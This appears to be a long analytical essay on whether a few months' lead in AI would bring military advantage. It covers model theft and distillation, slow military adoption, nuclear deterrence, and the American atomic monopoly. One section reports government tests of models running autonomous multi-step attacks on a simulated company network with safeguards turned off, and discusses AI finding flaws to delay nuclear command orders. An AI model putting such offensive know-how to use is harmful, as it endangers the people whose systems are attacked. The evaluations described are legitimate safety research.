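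Stealing a trained model would close the gap with that model at once, but the thief would still need enough chips to run it. Unless it had also stolen the methods, it would begin to fall behind again when the leader finished its next model. Accusations of theft are common and hard to judge from outside. DW reported accusations of intellectual property theft as Chinese models caught up in the summer of 2026. According to Heffernan, American critics said that Moonshot had used restricted chips and distillation to build its Kimi K3 model, and China's embassy called the claims entirely unfounded.

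People who change jobs take ideas with them. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned to China from the United States, but they are less typical than their fame suggests. Qian cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much, and their researchers have fewer chips for experiments. Staff movement probably does more to keep American companies level with each other than to help Chinese ones catch up, since a researcher can join an American competitor without leaving San Francisco.

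Scharre thought in 2024 that the spread of algorithms would be hard to control because researchers published their breakthroughs online. Open publication may help competitors less now. Qian cites an estimate that the later stages of training, which teach a model to do particular kinds of work, rose from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026. Those stages use specialised data and practice problems that competitors can't just download. A competitor can still train its own model on the finished model's answers, which is one reason distillation has become so contentious.

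### From a finished model to a stronger army

Buying a major weapon takes much longer than any of these leads lasts. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Pentagon's largest weapons programmes expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first version. Software is faster to deliver, but a model still has to work with the data and equipment an army already has.

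In *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) compare a military AI project to a ladder, because it has to succeed first as a software project, then as a data project and then as a machine-learning project. If each step had a 70% chance of success, only about a third of projects would reach the top. Even then, a good model may stay in the laboratory, or the troops may not get enough training to use it well. In armed forces, separate organisations usually run the computers, build the models and conduct the operations, so one can do its job well without helping the others. Grossman and Goldman think a force with a good enough model and a deep understanding of its data doesn't need the latest model.

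Many of these difficulties have little to do with how capable the model is. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most programmes stall between building a prototype and producing a system commanders trust. They need clean data, secure computers and a clear rule about who is responsible for a decision. Most military AI also needs an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut early in a war. Under its contract with the Pentagon, OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, so the armed forces can't build them into weapons or field equipment.

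The Cipher Brief therefore calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms. That goes too far, because the rival's armed forces need time as well. Suppose the United States gets some new AI capability *g* months before China, American forces take *a* months to put it into service and Chinese forces take *b* months. American forces then have it first by

*g* + *b* − *a* months.

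If *g* is 7 and both sides need three years to adopt the capability, American forces still start using it seven months before Chinese forces, so slow adoption delays the advantage but doesn't remove it. But if China needs only two years and the United States still needs three, *g* + *b* − *a* is −5, and Chinese forces have the capability five months before American ones. The sceptics are right that a modest difference in adoption speed can outweigh the whole American lead in models.

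Whether China adopts AI faster than the United States is uncertain. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre believe China's policy of joining civilian and military technology gives it a structural advantage. They describe American agencies as slow to buy, resistant to change and without early access to new models. But China's armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so there is little evidence of how well they use what they buy. Qian warns that Americans often mistake a target in a Chinese government document for an achievement.

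An army can have every reason to adopt AI quickly and still lag well behind the state of the art. Scharre, who visited Ukraine in 2024, described the use of AI on the battlefield there as several years behind. Both sides rely on drones that a distant pilot steers by radio, and both jam the radio signals. Scharre watched a Ukrainian developer, "essentially a guy in his garage", demonstrate a partial solution. The pilot chose a target and let go of the controls, and the drone flew the last stretch by keeping the same patch of pixels in the centre of its camera image.

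Grossman and Goldman add that more expensive weapons have used this "pixel-lock" method since the 1970s. The advance was making it cheap enough for large numbers of small drones. Auterion, an American start-up, worked with the Ukrainian company Vyriy Drone to mass-produce drones that use it. A frontier model six months ahead of its competitors would have contributed almost nothing to this work, but the case is weaker evidence about strategic planning or hacking, where an army might use the best model directly.

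Hegseth's January memorandum tried to shorten the delay by setting a 30-day target for getting newly released models to the armed forces. A model delivered on day 30 would have less than three weeks left at the top of Epoch AI's index if it stayed there for the median seven weeks. There is little public evidence of how often the Pentagon has met the target, and The Cipher Brief reports that funding didn't follow the announcement. The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. This limited the military's access to one of the strongest families of models, although the National Security Agency has used Anthropic's Mythos.

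The target also covers only the first part of the process. A staff officer can use a new model to summarise reports on the day it arrives, but before a missile crew can let it choose what to fire at, somebody has to connect it to the sensors, test it under jamming and train the crew.

### If a few months became worth years

All the evidence so far comes from a period when AI has improved quickly but not explosively. Chan and colleagues think AI research might speed up tenfold if AI took over all of it. A seven-month lead would then equal almost six years of progress at today's pace. As in Davidson's growth example, the lead could stay the same in months while the gap in ability grew enormously.

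Some of the leaks might close at the same time. A company whose AI was rapidly improving itself could keep its newest models in-house, which would prevent competitors from copying their answers. By the Institute for Progress's estimate, the lead could then grow towards 13 months even if compute were the only advantage American research had. AI could also speed up adoption by writing the software that connects old systems, running simulated tests and helping to train staff.

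There are some signs that the gap is widening. CFR suggests that American companies may be pulling ahead because they use AI to develop the next generation of models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap between open and closed models grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, but a change this small could have many causes, including the timing of a few releases.

An intelligence explosion would speed up weapons design more than weapons production. The leader would have a few months, or perhaps a year, before its rival's research accelerated too. That could be long enough to design remarkable weapons, but probably not to build many of them. To use such a short lead, a state would need something it could deploy almost immediately.

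### Hacking as the fastest route

An intelligence agency can start hacking with a new model at once, because it already has the computers and operators it needs. Recent events suggest that better models can affect security within two months, faster than any weapons programme produces results. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model could find software flaws by itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find and fix flaws, though the timing doesn't prove that it caused all of the increase.

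Defenders benefited in this case, but a fix protects only the people who install it. Armed forces often run old software and take a long time to approve changes, so their networks could stay exposed for years to flaws that an attacker's AI found in minutes. A lead of a few months is therefore most likely to matter in cyber.

UK AISI tests how far a model can get without human help in a simulated attack on a company network. The simulation has about 20 computers and 32 steps, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the best American models completed 28.5 steps on average. The two most reliable models finished the whole attack in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts. The testers turned off the American models' usual safeguards to measure what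 they could do at their best.

A state can easily afford an attempt. AISI estimates that a full-length run costs about $85 with the older American models it tested, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity in September 2026, the highest level in its own safety framework. The level is for models that could find and exploit flaws in well-protected real systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on them, without a human directing each step. The rating is the company's own judgement, and companies may set such ratings cautiously. It is still significant because OpenAI planned to sell the model, and the rating brought restrictions that made it less useful to customers.

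A lead in hacking also erodes. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that freely available models have caught up enough that restricting Mythos matters much less. Kimi K3's results suggest he dismissed the lead too early, because the model came out three months after Mythos Preview and was still well behind the best American models. But Grossman and Goldman point out that smaller specialised models found some of the same flaws as Mythos. An attacker may need only one flaw that its victim has missed, so a rival with a weaker model can still be dangerous.

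The simulation is also much easier than a defended military network. Nobody is watching for intruders, no security tools block the model, and it faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The designers included a route to the end and gave the model initial access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's one success only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has been given access.

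The simulation isn't designed to reproduce some features of military networks. The most important networks may have no connection to the internet and may run specialised equipment that an attacker can't buy and practise on. But a state would combine its models with skilled hackers and years of espionage, so the test may also understate what the leader could do. It is harder to judge how much damage an intrusion would cause. Disabling an enemy's armed forces would be harder than reading its email, which requires access to only one network, because the attacker would have to break into many separate networks unnoticed and then make them all fail at once, using tools it couldn't test on the real systems.

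## Would nuclear deterrence hold against a far more advanced rival?

A state with much better AI might win every battle against a weaker rival and still be unable to conquer it, because the rival could destroy the stronger state's cities with nuclear weapons. The power gained from a lead in AI therefore depends heavily on whether AI could take away the rival's ability to retaliate. An article in Lawfare points out that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race won't rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate, no matter who wins.

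### Why a weak state with nuclear weapons is hard to conquer

A state has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces can survive an attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. The United States keeps missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, and has nuclear bombers. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks. Britain relies on submarines alone.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon uses the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about half as many people as South Korea. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but can't safely invade, because a few North Korean missiles might get through. The example is less clear-cut than Fearon suggests,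 since nobody invaded North Korea between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. During that period, North Korea had China as an ally and enough conventional weapons near the border to devastate Seoul.

Fearon says nuclear weapons turn a conflict between major powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose a state gains *V* if its opponent backs down, gets nothing if it backs down itself, and loses *C* in a nuclear war. If standing firm leads to nuclear war with probability *p* and otherwise makes the opponent back down, it is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC*. The state should therefore stand firm as long as

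*p* < *V* / (*V* + *C*).

Suppose each side would lose 99 in a nuclear war. If North Korea's ruler values staying in power at 99, he will accept up to a 50% risk of nuclear war. If the United States values removing him at 1, it will accept only a 1% risk, so it backs down first. Better tanks don't change this result. Better AI would change it if it reduced the United States' loss by limiting the damage North Korea could do.

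### What an attacker would have to achieve

Fearon thinks AI could free its owner from this logic in only two ways. It could enable a first strike that destroyed virtually all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, or a near-perfect defence against them. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed a third way, disabling the enemy's command networks. The table combines their points with Fearon's.

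| Target | How AI could help the attacker | How the defender could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine sonar, magnetic and satellite readings to pick out faint signals | Play recordings of submarines as decoys, jam sensors, stay in home waters |
| Missiles on trucks | Search images and intercepted signals faster than human analysts can | Cover roads with netting, build dummy trucks, drive faster |
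| Command networks | Find software flaws and use them to delay an order to retaliate | Cut the systems off from outside networks, keep backups, give crews orders in advance |
| Missiles in flight | Predict their paths and tell warheads from decoys | Launch more missiles and decoys, use missiles that change course |

Many of these responses don't require good AI, or even much money. Submarines are especially hard to find because radar barely penetrates seawater and the ocean is full of noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one would gain very little from sinking the rest. If AI did make submarines easy to find in the oceans, Fearon cites a colleague's suggestion that the United States could keep its submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could keep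 its in Lake Baikal.

Disabling command networks might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may tell the captain to fire if an attack has destroyed the country. A cyberattack could still help an attacker by delaying the response while its missiles were in flight.

Missile defence has to work within about half an hour, against warheads that travel at 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy said the United States was considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and still stop only an arsenal the size of North Korea's. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon thinks a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in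 2025 to attack airfields, but a nuclear device may be harder to smuggle because detectors can sometimes pick up its radiation.

Defenders can also make some of their choices at random. Fearon points out that if a general decides where to attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice. A submarine captain could choose a route the same way. But a random route only keeps a rival from predicting where the submarine will go, so it doesn't help if the rival's sensors can detect the submarine directly.

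The attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy. It can test a missile or a sensor by itself, but the operation has thousands of steps that could fail. Probing the enemy's command network might look like the start of an attack. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the operation's chance of success. A state that attacked would have to rely on a simulation, and it would risk retaliation against its own cities if the simulation was wrong.

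### Ten submarines

A simple calculation shows how much an attacker depends on near-perfection. Suppose a state has ten submarines, and its enemy can find and destroy each of them with probability 0.95. If the ten outcomes are independent, the enemy destroys them all with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

It therefore has a 40% chance of leaving at least one submarine to retaliate. To reduce that chance to 1%, it would need a 99.9% chance of destroying each submarine.

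The outcomes might not be independent, though. Suppose the attacker relies on one new kind of sensor, which has a 95% chance of exposing every submarine and a 5% chance of exposing none. Each submarine still has a 95% chance of being destroyed, but now either all of them are destroyed or none are.

| | Independent outcomes | One shared sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of destroying all 10 submarines | 60% | 95% |
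| Chance of destroying all 20, if the state builds 10 more | 36% | 95% |
| Average number left if the attack on 10 is not perfect | 1.2 | 10 |

Building more submarines of the same kind doesn't help against the shared sensor. A breakthrough in sensing would therefore weaken any argument that relies on the number of things that must go right for the attacker, as Fearon's partly does. But a failed attack would be a worse disaster for the attacker, because the whole fleet would survive. The attacker would also need to know that its chance of success really was 95%, and a decoy it hadn't anticipated could fool the sensor every time.

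Having several kinds of nuclear weapons protects a country against a more advanced rival better than having more of one kind. A sensor that finds submarines, for example, might be useless for finding missile trucks in a forest. This is one reason the United States keeps three kinds of nuclear forces.

### Could the tracking problem be impossible to solve?

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike possible. One difficulty is sensor fusion, or combining many sensors' readings into a single picture. According to Fearon's summary, Geist thinks the attacker's version of this problem may be computationally intractable, meaning that no computer could solve it in a useful amount of time.

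The difficulty could come, for example, from matching sensor readings to objects. If three sensors each report 20 contacts, there are (20!)², or about 6 × 10³⁶, ways to decide which readings belong to the same objects, and every decoy adds more. No known method always finds the best match quickly as the numbers grow.

An attacker might still succeed. Computers often find good answers to matching problems like this one without checking every combination, and a sensor that gave each submarine a distinctive signature would make the matching easy. But a good answer may not be enough for an attacker that must not miss anything. Fearon reports Geist's claim as a certainty in one footnote and a possibility in another. Winter-Levy said he didn't know if he would go that far.

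Geist's other argument seems stronger. He thinks AI may help military deception more than detection, and could act as a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. A defender could use AI to design convincing decoys, or to vary its movements so that an attacker's AI learned the wrong patterns. The defender would need reasonably good AI to do this, but not the best.

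### The case that AI could undermine nuclear forces

History suggests that submarines and mobile missiles are easier to find than many people assume. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that the United States developed substantial abilities to track these weapons during and after the Cold War. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy accepts this history but says the Americans never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

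Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that more accurate weapons and better remote sensing have made nuclear forces increasingly vulnerable to attack. They had warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and they stood by the warning 17 years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. Nobody attempted a disarming strike in that time, but that is weak evidence that one would fail, since leaders have many other reasons not to start a nuclear war.

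AI could speed up this trend. Rendall and colleagues list Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang among those who worry that AI might find a rival's submarines and mobile launchers or create a missile defence that let nothing through. The policy researcher Govind Pimpale, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), argues that costs, rather than physics, have kept a disarming strike out of reach. A defender can't keep up if stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

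Pimpale expects that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A leading state could then build tens of thousands of space-based interceptors and a large network of radar satellites to search for the wakes of moving submarines. The same satellites could find missile trucks, so a rival would get less protection from having different kinds of weapons. Laser satellites might detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them.

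His own figures make the tenfold cut look optimistic. At two American rocket companies, research and development accounts for 28% to 48% of spending, administration and sales for another 21% or 22%, and the direct cost of what they sell for the remaining 31% to 51%. If AI made everything except the direct cost free, total costs would fall by only half to two-thirds. The $10 million interceptor would still cost $3 million to $5 million, several times as much as the missile. To reach a tenth of the original cost, AI would also have to cut the direct cost by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale thinks the direct cost could fall a great deal. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But the rival could also save money by building decoys instead of missiles.

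He also cites Lieber and Press's work on accuracy. Weapons that landed within metres of their targets could destroy silos with much smaller explosions, so a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. The lower death toll might make some leaders less reluctant to attack, though the other side could still retaliate with any weapons the strike missed.

### Time to respond, and whether partial success is enough

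Huge satellite networks would take years to build, and rivals would see them. A leader six to eight months ahead would probably not finish before its rival had similar AI and could cut its own costs. Pimpale's route therefore seems to require either a much longer lead or an intelligence explosion that also sped up manufacturing.

A breakthrough in software could be more dangerous. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. If a new model found missile trucks in that data, Winter-Levy noted, other countries might not know anything had changed, so they would have no reason to build decoys or drive their trucks differently until it was too late. He and Lalwani take this possibility seriously if AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Even then, the leading country would need time to test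 the system and convince a president to trust it.

Some strategists think an attacker doesn't need to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons. Supporters of damage limitation, long a part of American nuclear policy, see a big difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Most academic experts reply that a state which destroyed 90% of Russia's weapons would still suffer a catastrophe from the other 10%. Under the auction formula, partial success could still matter. If AI cut the expected American loss from 99 to 9, the risk the United States would accept to gain something worth 1 would rise from 1% to 10%. The United States would become a more dangerous opponent long before it could fight a nuclear war safely. North Korea's ruler would still accept a higher risk, because he has much more to lose by backing down.

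### Can anyone say what a superintelligence couldn't do?

These arguments all concern methods people can already imagine. The political theorists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh say a superintelligence would have powers humans have traditionally attributed to gods. Rendall and colleagues, who quote them, add that people speculating whether it could defeat a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat gorillas.

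Fearon calls this kind of argument "AGI Calvinball", after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He proposes isolating command systems to protect them from hacking, but his opponents can then suppose that AI brainwashes the people who run them. He admits he has no defence against that. But if AI could do anything that physics allows, he argues, there would be no point in racing to get it first, because no government could be trusted with such power. The only rational policy would be to destroy all work on such AI everywhere.

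He also argues that no AI can travel faster than light or calculate the future from information it doesn't have. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* supports the second point. In chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties grow until the outcome is unpredictable, and no amount of intelligence can remove every uncertainty. A commenter on the LessWrong version replies that an AI could fall far short of knowing everything and still be far more capable than humans. To sink a submarine fleet, it would need to know where the submarines are now, which is much easier than predicting the weather a year ahead.

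Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but they still killed people. The objection is fair if Fearon means that an unimaginable weapon is unlikely. His point about policy is harder to dismiss, because a government can't prepare a specific defence against something nobody can describe. It can still take general precautions, such as keeping several kinds of nuclear forces and watching for sudden progress in AI. Fearon's evidence supports his claim that a reliable disarming strike is "not likely", but he also concludes that AGI "will not" overturn the nuclear revolution, which nobody can know.

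However, uncertainty about superintelligence does little to support the case for racing, because the less anyone knows about the limits of such a system, the less reason there is to expect that a government could control it.

### What deterrence would leave open

Even if second-strike forces are safe, states may not believe it. The United States, China and Russia are sharply increasing their spending on tracking mobile missiles, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020). A country that fears for its missiles can respond by building more warheads, which may frighten its rivals.

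Some ways of making a nuclear force more secure also make accidents more likely. If a government fears that an enemy will cut its communications, it might allow lower-ranking officers to launch missiles. If it fears a strike without warning, it might prepare to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack, leaving little time to discover a false alarm. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side thinks the other may be about to strike, and a false belief about AI could cause such a crisis as easily as a true one. The same fear could lead a state to attack a rival's AI projects before they were finished.

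Nuclear deterrence also leaves much of a state's position in the world unprotected. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and most of the others have no nuclear-armed ally. A leader in AI could threaten many of these unprotected states without risking nuclear retaliation. Fearon thinks it might also use better targeting or hacking to seize disputed territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh.

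Economic and political pressure would be harder still to deter. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, Winter-Levy said, and still can't make it give up things it cares about deeply. But most disputes are about smaller things. A country whose industries were collapsing because a rival had much better AI could hardly threaten nuclear war to save its export markets. If it valued those markets at 1 and put the harm from nuclear war at 99, it would accept at most a 1% risk of war to keep them, and its rival would know that.

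## What the American atomic monopoly shows

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country that could make atomic bombs. No state has come closer to the position Aschenbrenner wants for America, which is sole control of a technology that might let it dominate everyone else. The Soviet Union, America's main rival, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, yet the United States neither forced it into a settlement nor stopped it from building its own bomb.

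### Racing a rival that had dropped out

In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, did the experiments that revealed nuclear fission. Allied scientists therefore had good reason to worry that Germany was ahead, according to The New York Review of Books. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, urging President Roosevelt to act. The United States then set up a small exploratory committee, began a larger research effort in late 1941, and decided in mid-1942 to bring in the army (Wellerstein, 2016, *FDR and the bomb*).

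According to the historian David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, fear of a German bomb drove the British and American projects, but Germany decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort to build one. For almost the whole of the Manhattan Project, the United States was racing against nobody. German physicists also misjudged the Allies. Bernstein and Cassidy recount that those whom the British interned in 1945 believed they were far ahead until they heard about Hiroshima.

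In late 1944, an American intelligence mission found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg, and the Allies learned that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had joined the project to deter Hitler, asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he was the only scientist who left for moral reasons. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled that those who stayed most often wanted to find out whether the theory was right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing some 40 years later and didn't claim to remember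 Groves's exact words.

Szilard stayed and tried to influence the project from inside. Before the war he had urged physicists to keep their fission research secret, with limited success at best, according to a study that Hatz reviews. In July 1945 he wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender. About 70 scientists signed it, but it did not reach Truman before the attack on Hiroshima. Neither Szilard's petition nor Rotblat's resignation changed what happened.

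By then the Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion and had taken on other purposes. Holloway thinks Truman mainly wanted to make Japan surrender, but also expected the bomb to help him deal with Stalin. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned the small Soviet bomb project into a crash programme.

### How long the lead lasted

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, four years and six weeks before the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. American predictions of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb had varied widely.

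| Who made the forecast | When | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research | September 1944 | Possible in three or four years |
| Groves | 1945 | As much as 20 years away |
| American intelligence | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| American intelligence | December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953 |
| American intelligence | July 1948 | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest |

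Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, notes that the three intelligence forecasts became more precise but less accurate. In July 1948, analysts thought the Soviet bomb was probably five years away, but the Soviet Union tested one less than 14 months later. According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test's detection, analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date three days before Truman announced that the test had happened.

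The analysts were wrong mainly because they underestimated the Soviet Union's uranium supply. The United States had a near-monopoly on high-grade ore, with a uranium content of 50% or more. It and Britain had also gained control of sources elsewhere and restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium, so the analysts concluded that the Soviet programme must be short of material. But the Soviet Union was using its own deposits in the Urals and ore that often contained only 1% or 2% uranium.

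Analysts had evidence that should have made them reconsider. An informant at a German factory reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. Such calcium could be used to separate uranium from its ore, and nobody could think of a non-nuclear use for so much of it. Calculations from the shipments suggested that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts decided that the programme could not be that large, because they estimated that the Soviets had too little ore.

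Burr says espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, the American lead might therefore have been five or six years. Soviet scientists also learned from what the Americans published after the war, and they knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, so they no longer had to wonder whether the effort was a waste of money.

However, the Soviet Union needed several more years after its first successful test to build a nuclear force. It had enough plutonium for its second bomb in November 1949 and its third at the end of December. Burr reports that it had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and didn't produce them in quantity until 1953. The United States was about four years ahead in building a first bomb, but closer to eight years ahead in building an arsenal that could do comparable damage.

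The American lead was shorter on the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 gave the American programme new urgency, and the United States tested a 10-megaton device on 1 November 1952. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes a CIA history that puts the first Soviet thermonuclear test "a scant nine months" later. Holloway calls that Soviet device an intermediate type and dates the first true Soviet "superbomb" to November 1955, which makes the lead three years. The American device was far more powerful than the Soviet one of 1953 but far too heavy for any bomber to carry, so which country was ahead in 1953 depends on whether one compares explosive power or practicality as a weapon.

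Norris (2013) writes in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the Soviet Union eventually matched each American advance in nuclear weapons, including smaller warheads and more accurate missiles. In his view, the United States could neither sustain its superiority nor take advantage of it.

### Too few bombs to win a war

Throughout the monopoly the United States had remarkably few bombs. The Department of Energy (1993) released the official figures only after the Cold War.

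| Year | American bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |

In September 1945 the air force asked for at least 123 bombs and preferably 466. The stockpile did not pass 123 until 1949, the year the monopoly ended. The bombs were also hard to use. A team of about 40 people needed two days to assemble one, and in 1948 only about 30 American bombers could carry them.

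Even a much larger attack might not have won a war. In May 1949 a military committee reported that atomic strikes on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, according to Holloway. That December the American chiefs of staff approved a war plan that assumed Soviet troops would overrun Western Europe anyway. The Western allies would hold Britain and North Africa, bomb the Soviet Union from a distance and later fight their way back onto the continent, as they had in 1944. Soviet planners seem to have expected a similar war. Their country had recently lost about 27 million people and still taken Berlin, so the threat of losing several million more was terrible but not clearly decisive.

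The monopoly did have political effects, but they weren't always the ones Washington wanted. American officials hoped the bomb would make Stalin more willing to compromise at a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945. Instead he became more stubborn, because he thought any concession would look like weakness and invite further pressure. Holloway concludes that the bomb made the Soviet Union more cautious about war but also less willing to give way in negotiations. The monopoly didn't make Americans feel safe either. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Safeguarding Democratic Capitalism* summarises the historian Melvyn Leffler's observation that fear gripped American officials even when their potential adversary had no atomic bomb, strategic air force or real navy.

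The best test of the monopoly came in June 1948, when Soviet forces blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin. In July Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe, the type that had dropped the bombs on Japan. These aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs, but he meant them as a signal that the United States would use such weapons to defend Western Europe. Stalin didn't attack the aircraft that supplied the city, and the bombers may have been one reason. But the monopoly couldn't make him open the roads. He kept the blockade going for another ten months and lifted it in May 1949, after the airlift had shown that the city could hold out.

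Secrecy may have made the arsenal seem more useful than it was. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that had put atomic weapons under civilian control. McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, 50 or 500, and said that hardly anyone outside the top of the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission knew.

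Having more bombs didn't make them easier to use. By the time China entered the Korean War in late 1950, the United States had almost 300 and the Soviet Union had very few. The Pentagon and the State Department studied using them in Korea but found few good targets, since a dispersed army could survive a bomb and the blast might hit nearby American troops. Bombing China would have widened a war that Washington wanted to contain. America's European allies objected strongly, and Truman didn't want to use the weapon again. President Eisenhower was more willing, and in 1953 he complained about the "tabu" against using atomic weapons.

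### The preventive-war debate

One could argue that the United States should use its monopoly before losing it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted Washington to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, went further, according to an obituary in *Life* magazine. He thought that if the United States was going to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, it might as well do it today. He expected war, and if it was coming, waiting would only give the Soviet Union time to arm.

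Military officers held similar views but were more guarded about them. Gentile, who studied American planning from 1945 to 1950, found that the idea of preventive war became widespread, but its supporters often expressed it cryptically because Americans disliked the thought of striking first. When Navy Secretary Francis Matthews gave a speech in August 1950 openly calling for a war to bring about peace, the administration disowned it.

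The National Security Council's *NSC-68* (1950), a secret strategy report that officials wrote after the first Soviet atomic test, considered and rejected an attack on the Soviet Union. It argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that bombing alone wouldn't make Moscow surrender. It called instead for a rapid military build-up, because officials expected the Soviet Union to be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack within four or five years.

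In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), an article on American strategy between 1949 and 1954, the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that officials took preventive war more seriously than people often suppose. Scholars single out this finding in a discussion of his work by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians of foreign policy. In a September 1953 memorandum to his secretary of state, Eisenhower wondered whether a long and ruinously expensive arms race would oblige the country to consider starting a war at the best moment it could choose. His administration formally ruled out preventive war the following year.

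In 1946 the United States could have attacked without fear of nuclear retaliation, but it had only nine bombs. By 1952 it had 841, and the Soviet Union still had few. Preventive attack looked most attractive when American strength was growing but about to lose its value, which is evidence against the view that a monopoly is the moment of greatest danger. Most discussion of preventive attack in the AI debate concerns a state that fears losing the race. This history suggests watching the leader too, particularly as its rival catches up.

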